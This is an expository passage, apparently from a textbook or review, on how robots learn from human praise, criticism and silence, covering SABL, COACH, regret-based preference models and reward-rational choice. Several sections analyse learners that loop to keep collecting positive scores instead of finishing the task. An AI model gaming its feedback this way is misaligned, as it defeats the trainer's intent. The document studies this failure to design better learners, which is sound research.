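So her silence is strong evidence that the robot made a mistake. A second silence after the same action would lower the probability that the action was correct from 14 per cent to about 3 per cent. If she were punishment-focused instead, with the two silence rates swapped, one silence would raise that probability from 50 per cent to 86 per cent. If she followed a balanced strategy and stayed silent 10 per cent of the time after both correct and incorrect actions, silence would leave it at 50 per cent.

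Praise and scolding, on the other hand, mean the same thing under every strategy. The factor 1 − μ+ appears in both probabilities of praise and cancels, so praise always favours "correct" by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Oddly, this means a scolding from an owner who rarely scolds is no stronger evidence than one from an owner who scolds all day.

For each situation, SABL keeps the probability that each action is the correct one. After each response, it multiplies these probabilities by the matching entries in the table of responses and rescales them. When the situation next occurs, it takes the action with the highest probability. With four possible actions, praise raises the probability of the chosen action from 25 to 86 per cent. A scolding lowers it to about 2 per cent and raises the other three to 33 per cent each, so the learner still has to find out which of them is right.

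### Working out the trainer's strategy

When a robot has a new owner, her silence rates are unknown. An extended version of the algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), estimates them from her responses to actions that the evidence so far suggests are correct or incorrect.

Suppose the owner has told her robot that stepping onto the rug is wrong. The robot considers three strategies equally likely: balanced (both silence rates 0.1), reward-focused (0.1 and 0.9) and punishment-focused (0.9 and 0.1). At first, silence on an unfamiliar square would not be evidence either way, because the reward-focused and punishment-focused possibilities cancel out. The robot then steps onto the rug by accident, and she says nothing. With ε = 0.05, the probability of silence here is 0.86 if she is reward-focused, 0.14 if she is punishment-focused and 0.1 if she is balanced. This raises the probability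 that she is reward-focused from 33 to 78 per cent. If she is now silent after one of two possible actions on an unfamiliar square, the probability that this action was correct is about 25 per cent.

Usually nobody has told the learner any correct actions, so I-SABL has to work out the target policy and the strategy together. It starts with a random guess at the policy and uses the record of past responses to see which silence rates would be plausible if that guess were right. It weighs all possible silence rates by their plausibility and chooses the best action for each situation. Then it repeats the process with the new policy until the policy stops changing. The action it chooses is the one with the highest value of

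α × (praises − scoldings) + β × silences

Here α is the weight of one explicit response and β is the weight of one silence. If the learner were certain that the owner had the reward-focused habits in the example, α would be ln 19, or about 2.9, and β would be ln(0.14 / 0.86), or about −1.8. Each silence would then count against the action about 0.6 times as much as a scolding. For a balanced trainer, β is zero, so the learner uses only the number of praises minus the number of scoldings, which is the same Δ that Advise uses.

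### How people trained a virtual dog

Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase rats from a field. A rat arrived every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog ran in one of four directions. Trainers could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers recruited volunteers for two studies from a university and from online dog-training groups, and later ran further studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In three of the Mechanical Turk studies the learner appeared as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. The researchers classified each training session by whether the person had responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones:

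| Strategy | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | 3 | 10 |

The way the volunteers were recruited probably explains much of their preference for reward. Many dog trainers avoid punishment on principle, and in the first volunteer study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. One participant wrote, "I tried to Reward only." On Mechanical Turk, 86 per cent of these sessions were balanced, and the researchers found no significant effect of the learner's appearance. Hardly anyone in either group relied mainly on punishment.

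About 8.5 per cent of the volunteers' explicit responses were wrong, compared with 3.4 per cent in the first Mechanical Turk study.

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that turned responses into rewards of +1 and −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. The dog learned all twelve correct responses in 53 per cent of SABL sessions, but in 17 per cent of sessions with the TAMER-like learner and 19 per cent with the Cobot-like one.

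This is a large difference, but it doesn't show that silence is useful, because SABL assumed a balanced strategy in this study and therefore ignored silence. Praise loops can't explain it either, since the dog's actions had no effect on where the next rat appeared. If a trainer responded several times to the same action, SABL counted only the last response, so the trainer could correct a mistake immediately, while the other two learners added all the responses together. This difference may explain some of SABL's advantage.

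The second study is better evidence about silence, because it compared SABL with I-SABL, which differs mainly in learning from silence. All the participants came from dog-training forums, and 26 completed at least one session. The dog learned everything in 50 per cent of I-SABL sessions and 23 per cent of SABL sessions. The two algorithms reached 75 per cent of the correct responses about equally fast, but I-SABL did better after that, as one would expect if it has to learn some correct actions before it can work out what the trainer's silence means.

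Cederborg and colleagues told half of their volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The learner did best when it treated silence as approval, even with labels from people who had been told the opposite. This may not mean that people naturally intend silence as approval, because the researchers had played the recorded games themselves, and their moves were on the whole much better than random. Labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad", so any rule that turned silence into approval had an advantage.

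### From verdicts to goals

The virtual dog had to learn twelve separate responses. Learning where to run when a rat came from the left did not help it respond to rats from above. But in the owner's room, a single goal determines the correct action on every square, so a comment on one step is also evidence about the others.

Loftin and colleagues tested this with a simulated trainer on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Each possible goal combined one of 48 destinations with a choice of which of two kinds of obstacle to avoid (one, the other, both or neither), which made 48 × 4 = 192 goals. The learner worked out the best policy for each goal in advance, then updated the probabilities of all 192 after each response from the trainer. Praise for a step to the right, for instance, raises the probability of every goal for which that is the best move.

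This is very close to inverse reinforcement learning, with comments instead of demonstrations. The owner's robot could do the same with its two hypotheses about the rug. If she scolds it for stepping onto the rug and ε is 0.05, the probability that she minds rises from 50 to 95 per cent. The robot can then plan its own route around an unexpected chair, which TAMER could not do.

The simulated trainers followed three strategies, and the learners made different assumptions about them. The table gives the average number of steps before the intended goal became the most probable:

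| Learner's assumption | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (I-SABL) | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| Balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| Reward-focused | 67 | 65 | usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 66 | usually failed | 51 |

A learner that wrongly assumes a balanced strategy ignores the information in silence but still learns the correct action eventually. Assuming the opposite of the trainer's strategy is much worse. Suppose the owner is reward-focused and the robot thinks she is punishment-focused. When it makes a mistake, she usually says nothing, and it takes this as approval. With the rates from the earlier example, she responds to mistakes with silence about nine times for every scolding, but one scolding cancels out fewer than two silences. More training therefore makes the robot more confident that its mistake is correct.

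I-SABL avoided these failures and always performed almost as well as a learner with the right assumption. It needed about 15 explicit responses on average from a punishment-focused trainer, compared with 39 from a balanced trainer, because the punishment-focused trainer's silence was increasingly evidence that it was doing well.

These trainers were ideal for I-SABL because they followed the model the algorithm uses and never changed their strategy. Real people sometimes change theirs. In the first volunteer study, the strategy differed between the first and second halves of the session in about 15 per cent of sessions, most often shifting from reward-focused to balanced. One participant explained that mistakes were acceptable while the dog was new to the task but deserved punishment once it had learned. Silence from such a trainer means "wrong" at first and little or nothing later, but I-SABL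 assigns it a single meaning for the whole session.

### Right, wrong and nothing in between

SABL treats every action as either correct or incorrect. Clipping the corner of the rug and driving down the middle of it are both mistakes, and SABL assumes the owner is equally likely to scold the robot for either. Repeated praise raises SABL's estimate of the probability that an action is correct, but it never makes the action rank above another correct one.

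He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, object that people often praise an action that is merely close to the best one, especially when they aren't sure what the best one is. In their model, the probability of praise falls gradually with distance from the trainer's preferred action:

P(praise) = μ+ × exp(−(a − λ)² / 2σ²)

Here a is the position of the chosen action, λ is the position of the preferred one and σ is the trainer's tolerance. Unlike in SABL, μ+ is the highest probability of praise. With σ = 1, an action one place away from the best gets praise 61 per cent as often as the best action does, and an action three places away about 1 per cent as often. In an experiment by He and colleagues, 40 people trained a virtual dog to choose among six points along an edge, where the dog could still catch the rat from a point near the best one. The researchers'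 method outperformed I-SABL. However, it needs a measure of distance between actions, which points along an edge have but which is less clear for actions such as "wait" and "turn left".

A verdict also doesn't show how much is at stake. SABL predicts the same comments whether the owner's penalty for the rug is 2 or 4. It also uses the same ε for trivial and serious matters, so her mistakes don't reveal the size of the penalty, though they would under the Boltzmann rule. The robot could learn to go around the rug without learning whether to cross it when the detour becomes twice as long.

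Loftin and colleagues suggest that if people could give stronger and weaker responses, a learner could treat emphatic praise as a more certain verdict. But they doubt that emphasis reliably shows how good an action was, since it might equally express frustration.

*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) tested how consistent such ratings are. The researchers showed 90 people 100 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then showed the same clips again without telling them. Half answered "good" or "bad", and half gave a score from 0 to 10. The first group gave the same answer both times for 76 per cent of the clips. The second group repeated its exact score for only 25 per cent, but came within two points for 78 per cent. The two kinds of feedback also correlated about equally well with the quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate. When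 the researchers filtered the noise from the scores, a robot learned better from them than from good-or-bad answers, so the strength of a response seems to contain usable information.

The study also suggests that verdicts themselves can be unreliable. Although the task was very simple, people changed their minds about nearly a quarter of the clips. If these changes were independent slips, they would imply an error rate of about 14 per cent, well above the rates that Loftin and colleagues measured. But some were probably not slips, because a third of the people who gave verdicts had a significantly different pattern of answers the second time.

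SABL and Advise assume that a given action deserves the same verdict throughout training. But *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found that people tended to praise an action if the learner had been doing badly and to criticise the same action if the learner had been doing fairly well. SABL would have to treat one of those responses as a mistake.

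## The third view: feedback as a measure of improvement

Suppose the owner's robot has walked straight across her rug every day for a week. It then takes a long way round, and she says "good". A month later, when it usually takes the shortest way round, she may well say "no" if it takes the long way again. Both reactions make sense if she is comparing the robot's behaviour with what it usually does.

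Researchers call this *policy-dependent feedback*, because her reaction to an action depends on the learner's current policy. There were hints of it in earlier studies. Cobot's most enthusiastic user, for instance, gave less and less feedback as Cobot improved, but may have just grown tired of the program.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues looked for stronger evidence in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told participants that the dog had already had some training and was now "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After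 every step, participants set a slider that ran from punishments such as a mild electric shock, through "do nothing", to praise and treats. The researchers converted the slider's position to a number from −50 to 50.

Each participant watched the dog walk to the goal three times. Their feedback had no effect, because the researchers had programmed all three walks. On the first two, the dog was bad for one group of participants, alright for another and good for a third. On the last walk every dog was alright, so its first step was the same action in the same place for everybody:

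| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback for the first step of the last walk | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The group that had watched a bad dog differed significantly from each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since everyone gave this feedback at the same point in the session. The evidence that people praise an improved dog is weaker than the evidence that they treat it more kindly. The mean of 9.8 was only just significantly above zero. It was also well below the median of 24, so some participants must have punished the dog even though it had improved.

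*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a similar inconsistency in people who scored a learner's play as they watched it. In two of three games, the same person gave quite different scores to similar stretches of play. The paper suggests this happens because people reward a learner for trying at first and expect results later. However, its plots don't show how good the learner was when it got each score, so careless scoring could produce the same pattern.

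### Better than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour in that situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This is the action value minus the value of the state, both under the learner's current policy.

At the edge of the rug, stepping forward still has a return of 5 and stepping sideways, onto the short detour, 7.29. Suppose the robot can also step back and take the long way round, which reaches the door in six moves, for a return of 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9. The advantage of each step depends on which one the robot usually takes:

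| Usual step | Advantage of stepping forward | Advantage of stepping back | Advantage of stepping sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (over the rug) | 0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Back (the long way round) | −0.9 | 0 | +1.4 |
| Sideways (the short detour) | −2.3 | −1.4 | 0 |

An owner whose feedback followed this table would praise a robot that usually crosses the rug for taking the long way round, and praise it more for taking the short detour. Once the robot had learned the short detour, she would criticise it for taking the long way.

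Her praise would also fade. If the robot takes the short detour with probability p and otherwise crosses the rug, V is 5 + 2.29p. The advantage of stepping sideways is then

7.29 − (5 + 2.29p) = 2.29 × (1 − p)

This falls from 2.29 when the robot never takes the detour to about 1.1 when it takes it half the time, and to 0 when it always takes it. The advantage of stepping back becomes negative once p exceeds about 40 per cent.

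These patterns match what behaviour analysts teach trainers to do, and MacGlashan and colleagues explain why they are useful. If praise fades, the trainer gradually has less to do and never has to declare the training finished. The learner can tell which lessons matter most if feedback varies with the size of the improvement. A trainer who praises mediocre steps in the right direction can guide a learner that would be unlikely to find the best behaviour alone.

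### Checking the model against the dog experiment

The advantage fits the dog experiment only partly. An alright dog that does what it always does has an advantage of zero, so its trainers should have left the slider in the middle. But they gave it −18.3 on average, the harshest feedback of the three groups, whereas the model predicts the harshest feedback for the good dog that had got worse.

The trainers therefore seem to have judged the dog partly against the target. They knew it was supposed to hurry and had seen a good dog do so. They may also have hoped that it would improve after two rounds of correction. This is an inference from the published averages, and MacGlashan and colleagues do not draw it.

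The target can't be the whole explanation, because the dog's step fell equally short of it in all three groups. A standard between the robot's usual return and the best possible return fits better. Suppose the owner's standard lies a fraction w of the way from the usual return to the best. Her feedback for taking the long way round would then be 0.9 − 2.29w if the robot usually crosses the rug, and −1.4w if it usually takes the long way. For any w between 0 and about 0.4, she praises the first robot and criticises the second, as the dog's trainers did. She would criticise a robot that used to take the short detour even more harshly than one that usually takes the long way. The experiment didn't show this, but the difference between the two corresponding groups may be due to chance, or people may have been especially annoyed by a dog that had ignored them twice.

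### Putting a person in the critic's place

Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts. An *actor* chooses the actions, and a *critic* estimates whether each one turned out better or worse than expected. On average, a good critic's estimate equals the advantage. If people's feedback also resembles the advantage, a person can do the critic's job. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and named it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each reaction, it changes the policy by

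Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, α is the size of the adjustment and f is the feedback. The symbol ∇π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely. Dividing by π(a | s) compensates for the fact that the robot takes some actions, and therefore hears about them, more often than others.

Suppose the robot is choosing only between stepping forward and stepping sideways. It keeps a preference score for each and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, starting at 50 per cent each. With α = 1, a "good" worth +1 raises the probability of stepping sideways to 73 per cent. A second raises it to 82 per cent and a third to 87 per cent. Even faint praise always makes an action more likely, and silence changes nothing. I-SABL would instead try to infer whether the owner's silence meant approval.

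If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. The owner can't see the robot's policy directly, so she has to estimate it by watching what the robot does.

In theory, COACH can also learn from a trainer who uses a different standard, as long as that standard depends on the situation and not on the action. An owner who compared every step with the best possible one would never praise the robot, but COACH would still learn on average, because she would criticise worse steps more severely. So although the dog's trainers seemed to judge it partly against the target, this may not affect COACH much. This holds if the algorithm credits each reaction to a single action. If it also credits earlier actions, constant mild criticism gives the robot an incentive to end the run early, whether or not it has done what the owner wanted.

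In practice COACH does credit earlier actions, because people react late and don't comment on every step. In a test on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, COACH matched each reaction to what the robot had been doing six steps, or 0.2 seconds, earlier. It also kept an *eligibility trace*, a running record of past actions in which older ones count for less. For ordinary praise and criticism (+1 and −1), an action one second older got about a fifth as much credit. The trainer could also reward a whole sequence of actions with one button press, which gave a special reward of +4. For that reward, an action one minute older still got more than 80 per cent as much credit.

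### When praise tapers off

One of the researchers trained the TurtleBot with a games controller. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. For one behaviour, the trainer used a technique from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow a pink ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then gave it the +4 reward. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

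TAMER predicts the trainer's feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget old lessons when it learned new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the problem deliberately. They used many rewards in quick succession to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

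For example, suppose that with both objects in view, TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying still and 4 for driving forward. The robot stays still and gets a reward of only 1. TAMER then lowers its prediction for staying still, perhaps to 3, so driving forward now has the higher prediction. Weak praise can therefore act as punishment, which is a serious problem if people naturally praise less as a learner improves. COACH avoids this problem because it uses feedback to adjust the policy directly, without predicting the feedback.

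The TurtleBot study had only one trainer, who knew how the algorithms worked and deliberately reduced the praise over time. It shows that tapering praise can make TAMER unlearn a behaviour, but not how often this would happen with ordinary users.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from images. This version, Deep COACH, learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise in the computer game Minecraft. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes, from fewer than 100 reactions. Most of the early feedback was criticism, and the trainers had almost stopped responding by the time the learner patrolled correctly. A version of TAMER with a similar network also learned to reach the block, but it needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed, and it sometimes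 permanently forgot what it had learned. The trainers were again members of the research team.

Deep COACH gets more out of each reaction by storing the behaviour that led up to it and learning from that recording repeatedly. This can be a problem if feedback is policy-dependent, because the algorithm corrects for changes in how likely it is to take each action, but not for changes in how the trainer would judge that action. If the owner's robot stored her "good" for taking the long way round, it would keep learning from that praise even after she started to criticise the route.

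### COACH with other kinds of feedback

A trainer who doesn't know how the learner works may not give the kind of feedback it expects. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a simulated trainer. They compared TAMER and COACH with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that treats feedback as reward and estimates action values from it:

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
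|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the goal and penalties for forbidden squares | Learned the task | Sometimes failed | Did poorly without an eligibility trace and reasonably with one |
| The same, plus praise for every correct step | Looped to avoid ending the run | Did best | Did well |
| The advantage | Did poorly for a long time, and still failed after 100 runs in 14% of trials | Never improved in 29% of trials | Did best |

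Each algorithm did best with the feedback that suited it. COACH was the most adaptable of the three, but it needed the trace to learn from rewards that came only at the end.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH algorithm is flawed because it has no discount rate, so it weights later rewards as heavily as immediate ones. In their example, one route earns 4 and then 10, while another earns 10 at once and then nothing. With a discount rate of 0.5, the first is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 and the second is worth 10. COACH compares 14 with 10 and wrongly takes the first route.

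Their variant, E-COACH (for "episodic"), multiplies the feedback at step t of a run by γᵗ and lets it affect all earlier actions in that run equally. They prove that it converges with three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward for a step, a score of 1 for a correct step or 0 for an incorrect one, and the advantage. As with COACH, the proofs guarantee only a policy at which small changes stop helping.

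E-COACH also works with advantage feedback. The advantage already takes the future into account, and E-COACH then adds the feedback for later steps, but those later advantages average out to zero. If the robot arrives at the rug and steps forward or sideways with equal probability, for example, the two advantages are −1.1 and +1.1. They make the learning noisier, but they don't favour one earlier action over another.

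The proof for correct and incorrect steps assumes that a learner that is always right collects a 1 at every step for ever, which no other policy can match. But in many tasks, doing the right thing ends the run. On the owner's two-tile path, walking to the door earns 1.9, while going back and forth earns 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + … ≈ 5.3. Since E-COACH maximises this sum, it would have the same reason to stay on the path as a robot that treats praise as reward. E-COACH and Q-learning both did well with this feedback in Shah and colleagues' grid, but Q-learning fell into this kind of loop in the earlier simulation.

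### Mistaking advantage for reward

People also seem to judge whether behaviour is good for the situation when they compare two clips of it. Most systems that learn from comparisons of short clips assume that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Suppose the owner watches two clips that both start at the edge of her rug. In one, the robot takes the first two steps of the short detour. In the other, it steps back and then returns to where it started. The robot doesn't reach the door or touch the rug in either clip, so both have a total reward of 0. Under that assumption she should be indifferent, but most people would prefer the first clip.

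Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far each step falls short of the best one available:

regret of a step = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

The asterisks mean that the learner behaves as well as possible from then on. Regret is an advantage with the sign reversed, measured against the best possible behaviour instead of the learner's usual behaviour. Both steps of the detour have zero regret, while stepping back has a regret of 7.29 − 5.9 ≈ 1.4. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives an 80 per cent probability that the owner prefers the first clip.

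The researchers tested this with a game in which a van earns money by reaching a destination and loses it by hitting sheep. They taught people the rules, asked them to compare pairs of short clips, and obtained 1,812 usable comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted these better than total reward did. Its average error was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57 per cent to the answer a person chose, compared with 54 per cent for total reward and 50 per cent for guessing. Even the regret model leaves a lot about people's choices unexplained, although some of the answers were ties, which neither model can predict with confidence.

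If people judge by regret, a system that assumes they add up rewards learns an estimate of the *optimal advantage*, Q\* − V\*, instead of the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). At the edge of the rug, the optimal advantage is 0 for stepping sideways, −1.4 for stepping back and −2.3 for stepping forward.

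If the estimate is exact, the mistake does no harm. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a robot that maximises the total still behaves perfectly and can't gain by going round a loop. The optimal advantage is the original reward after potential shaping, with V\* as the potential. It also makes learning easier, because the best step in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. In simulations, Q-learning learned faster from it than from the true reward.

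Comparisons between clips of equal length don't fix a zero point, so the estimated scores may all be too high by the same amount. If each step scores 1.5 too much, the detour to the door is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.81 × 1.5 + 0.729 × 1.5 ≈ 5.2. Repeatedly stepping sideways off the edge and back is worth about 7.7, so the robot never reaches the door, even though nobody praised it too much.

Knox and colleagues measured this effect in 1,080 simulated runs with preferences that followed the regret model. They compared a learner that treated the estimate as reward with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the highest-scoring loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task was supposed to end. Positive loops kept the first learner going forever,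 and negative ones made it stop as soon as it could.

A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the run has ended, with the score for each step of doing nothing fixed at 0. This gives the other scores a fixed point of comparison. In the simulations, it moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but some bias remained. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, because adding 1.5 to every score doesn't change which is highest. TAMER also chooses actions this way, so its focus on the immediate step would be an advantage with a trainer who always judged against the best possible step.

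Changes in the learner's usual behaviour further complicate live feedback that depends on it. For a robot whose habits never change, the advantage is again potential shaping, with V as the potential, and is safe to use as reward. But a robot's habits change as it learns, so it may remember praise from when it was bad at the task alongside criticism from when it was good, and these no longer have to cancel out around a loop. This may be why Q-learning struggled with advantage feedback in the simulation, and it supports the conclusion in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that policy-dependent feedback is mathematically distinct from reward.

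Later work has examined how far people can follow the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people compare clips in a similar van game. When they displayed each clip's regret or total reward beside it, people's choices moved towards the displayed quantity, even though nobody had told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the two also worked. But when the researchers switched to a new game, only the lessons in total reward still had an effect. They suspect that participants were tired, since regret is harder to work out. Rewording the question helped in some cases. An engineer can therefore influence, at least a little, what a comparison means by changing how she asks for it.

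The same paper distinguishes good decisions from lucky outcomes. If the robot takes a risky short cut over polished boards and happens not to slip, the regret model predicts that the owner will mark it down for the decision. An owner who judges by the outcome would prefer the short cut. The 2022 experiment could not distinguish these two kinds of judgement, because nothing in its van game happened by chance.

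Two papers from 2026 disagree about what people can be expected to know. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* applies regret to chatbot answers, arguing that people compare what they see with better alternatives they imagine. *SP3O* objects that the regret model requires people to know or estimate the optimal advantage. Its own model only requires them to understand what usually happens under the policy they are judging. The owner may know her robot's habits well without knowing the best route through a cluttered house. However, Knox and colleagues deliberately chose a game in which bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to find, and regret still predicted people's choices better than total reward did.

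## The fourth view: feedback as a choice between options

When the owner says "good", she could have said "no". Jeon and colleagues treat her reaction as a choice between the two, and assume that she usually picks the one that fits her intended reward better. They call this a *reward-rational choice*. The choice is often implicit, because nobody lists the options and the person may not think about the alternatives.

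### Options and what they stand for

To apply this idea to a new kind of feedback, an engineer has to specify a choice set and a grounding function. The *choice set* contains all the options the person giving feedback could have picked, even if nobody showed them to her. The *grounding function*, ψ, maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. This mapping is needed because the robot's reward function can score a route across the room but not the word "good".

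When the owner compares two routes on a screen, the choice set contains those two routes and each one stands for itself. The options are less obvious with an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. A rational person stops the plan only if she would prefer that nothing happened. A robot that aims to serve her but is unsure what she wants should therefore leave the switch working and wait, as long as she doesn't make too many mistakes. The robot can learn about her goals from a shutdown only if she chose it, not if lightning cut the power.

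Jeon and colleagues extend this to a robot in the middle of a run. The owner can do nothing, which stands for the trajectory the robot was going to follow, or press the off switch, which stands for the same trajectory up to that moment, after which the robot stays where it is. If she switches it off at the edge of the rug, the robot can infer that she would rather have it stand there with the job unfinished than carry on.

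This inference concerns only what lay on the robot's planned route. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the robot was heading across the rug, it can't learn from the owner's use of the switch how she feels about a kind of floor that was not on its route.

Once the engineer has chosen the options and their meanings, the Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each:

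P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

If an option stands for several possible trajectories, the rule uses their average reward. The robot then updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, as it did when the owner chose between two routes.

The engineer can get the choice set wrong. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this error can make the inferred reward worse, and that it is a particular risk with implicit choices because nobody observes the options the person rejected.

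### A person who settles for good enough

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, which means that they settle for an option that is good enough instead of finding the best one. They assume that the person's reward falls short of the best available by a fixed margin m on average:

Σ P(c) · r(ψ(c)) = r_max − m

Many patterns of choice satisfy this equation. To avoid assuming anything else about the person, Jeon and colleagues select the pattern with the highest *entropy*, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), which measures how unpredictable her choices are. The standard method is to introduce one multiplier for each constraint, here β for the average reward and λ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero gives

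−ln P(c) − 1 + β · r(ψ(c)) + λ = 0

so P(c) is proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), which is the Boltzmann rule. The margin determines β. As m shrinks to zero, β grows without limit, and if m is the shortfall that random choice would produce, β is 0.

For two options whose rewards differ by d, the average shortfall is d times the probability of picking the worse one:

m = d / (1 + exp(βd))

With β = 1 and a difference of 2, the person picks the worse option 12 per cent of the time and m is about 0.24. If m stays the same when the options differ by 4, her β falls to about 0.69. The derivation therefore supports the shape of the rule within one choice set, but not the use of the same β for all her choices. Jeon and colleagues allow a separate β for each piece of feedback when they combine several.

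Requiring an exact average shortfall also causes a problem when the options are close in value. If two options differ by only 0.4, an average shortfall of 0.24 means she picks the worse one about 60 per cent of the time, which would make β negative. A more natural assumption is that 0.24 is the largest average shortfall she will accept. The same derivation then implies that she chooses at random between options this close together.

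### Praise as a comparison with an unseen route

Jeon and colleagues model reward and punishment as a choice between two options, +1 and −1. Praise (+1) stands for the trajectory the robot followed, ξ_R. Punishment (−1) stands for the trajectory the trainer expected, ξ_E. They include the expected trajectory because people judge a learner's behaviour against what they expected, as in the virtual-dog experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

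The probability of praise is

P(+1 | r) = exp(β · r(ξ_R)) / [exp(β · r(ξ_R)) + exp(β · r(ξ_E))]

and the probability of punishment has the same denominator, with exp(β · r(ξ_E)) on top. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of praise, and the logarithm of the odds is

ln [P(+1) / P(−1)] = β · [r(ξ_R) − r(ξ_E)]

With β = 1, the owner praises the robot 73 per cent of the time if its behaviour is worth 1 more than she expected, and 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 more. If it is worth 2 less, she praises it 12 per cent of the time.

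The same formula describes a choice between two routes on a screen. The owner picks the route the robot took over the one she had in mind when she says "good", and picks the one she had in mind when she says "no". Comparisons measure only relative value, so her praise is evidence that the robot did better than she expected, but not that it did well.

The robot has seen only one of these two routes. In the off-switch example, it could work out both options, because it had planned one itself and the other was to stand still. Here, the owner may have only imagined the route she expected. Jeon and colleagues note that the robot need not have observed that route, but they don't explain how to find it, and none of their experiments uses reward and punishment.

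### What one punishment reveals

An example in a larger room shows how much the missing route matters. The robot can reach the door in four steps over the rug or in six steps around it. It assigns equal probability to two possible goals. Under the first, only speed matters, and each step has a reward of −1. Under the second, the rug matters too, and crossing it adds a further reward of −4. There is no discounting, and β is 1. The robot crosses the rug in four steps, and the owner punishes it.

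The crossing is worth −4 if only speed matters and −8 if the rug matters too. Suppose first that she had expected the six-step detour, which is worth −6 either way. The probability of punishment is then

exp(−6) / [exp(−4) + exp(−6)] ≈ 0.12 if only speed matters

exp(−6) / [exp(−8) + exp(−6)] ≈ 0.88 if the rug matters too

and the updated probability that the rug matters is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88. Other expectations lead to other conclusions:

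| What she expected | Probability of punishment if only speed matters | Probability of punishment if the rug matters too | Updated probability that the rug matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six-step detour | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| A slower, five-step crossing of the rug | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| The best route for her goal | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

If she had expected a five-step route over the rug, any penalty for crossing the rug would apply to both the expected route and the actual one, so it would cancel out. The robot would have done one step better than expected whatever her goal is, so the punishment would look like a mistake and the robot would learn nothing about the rug.

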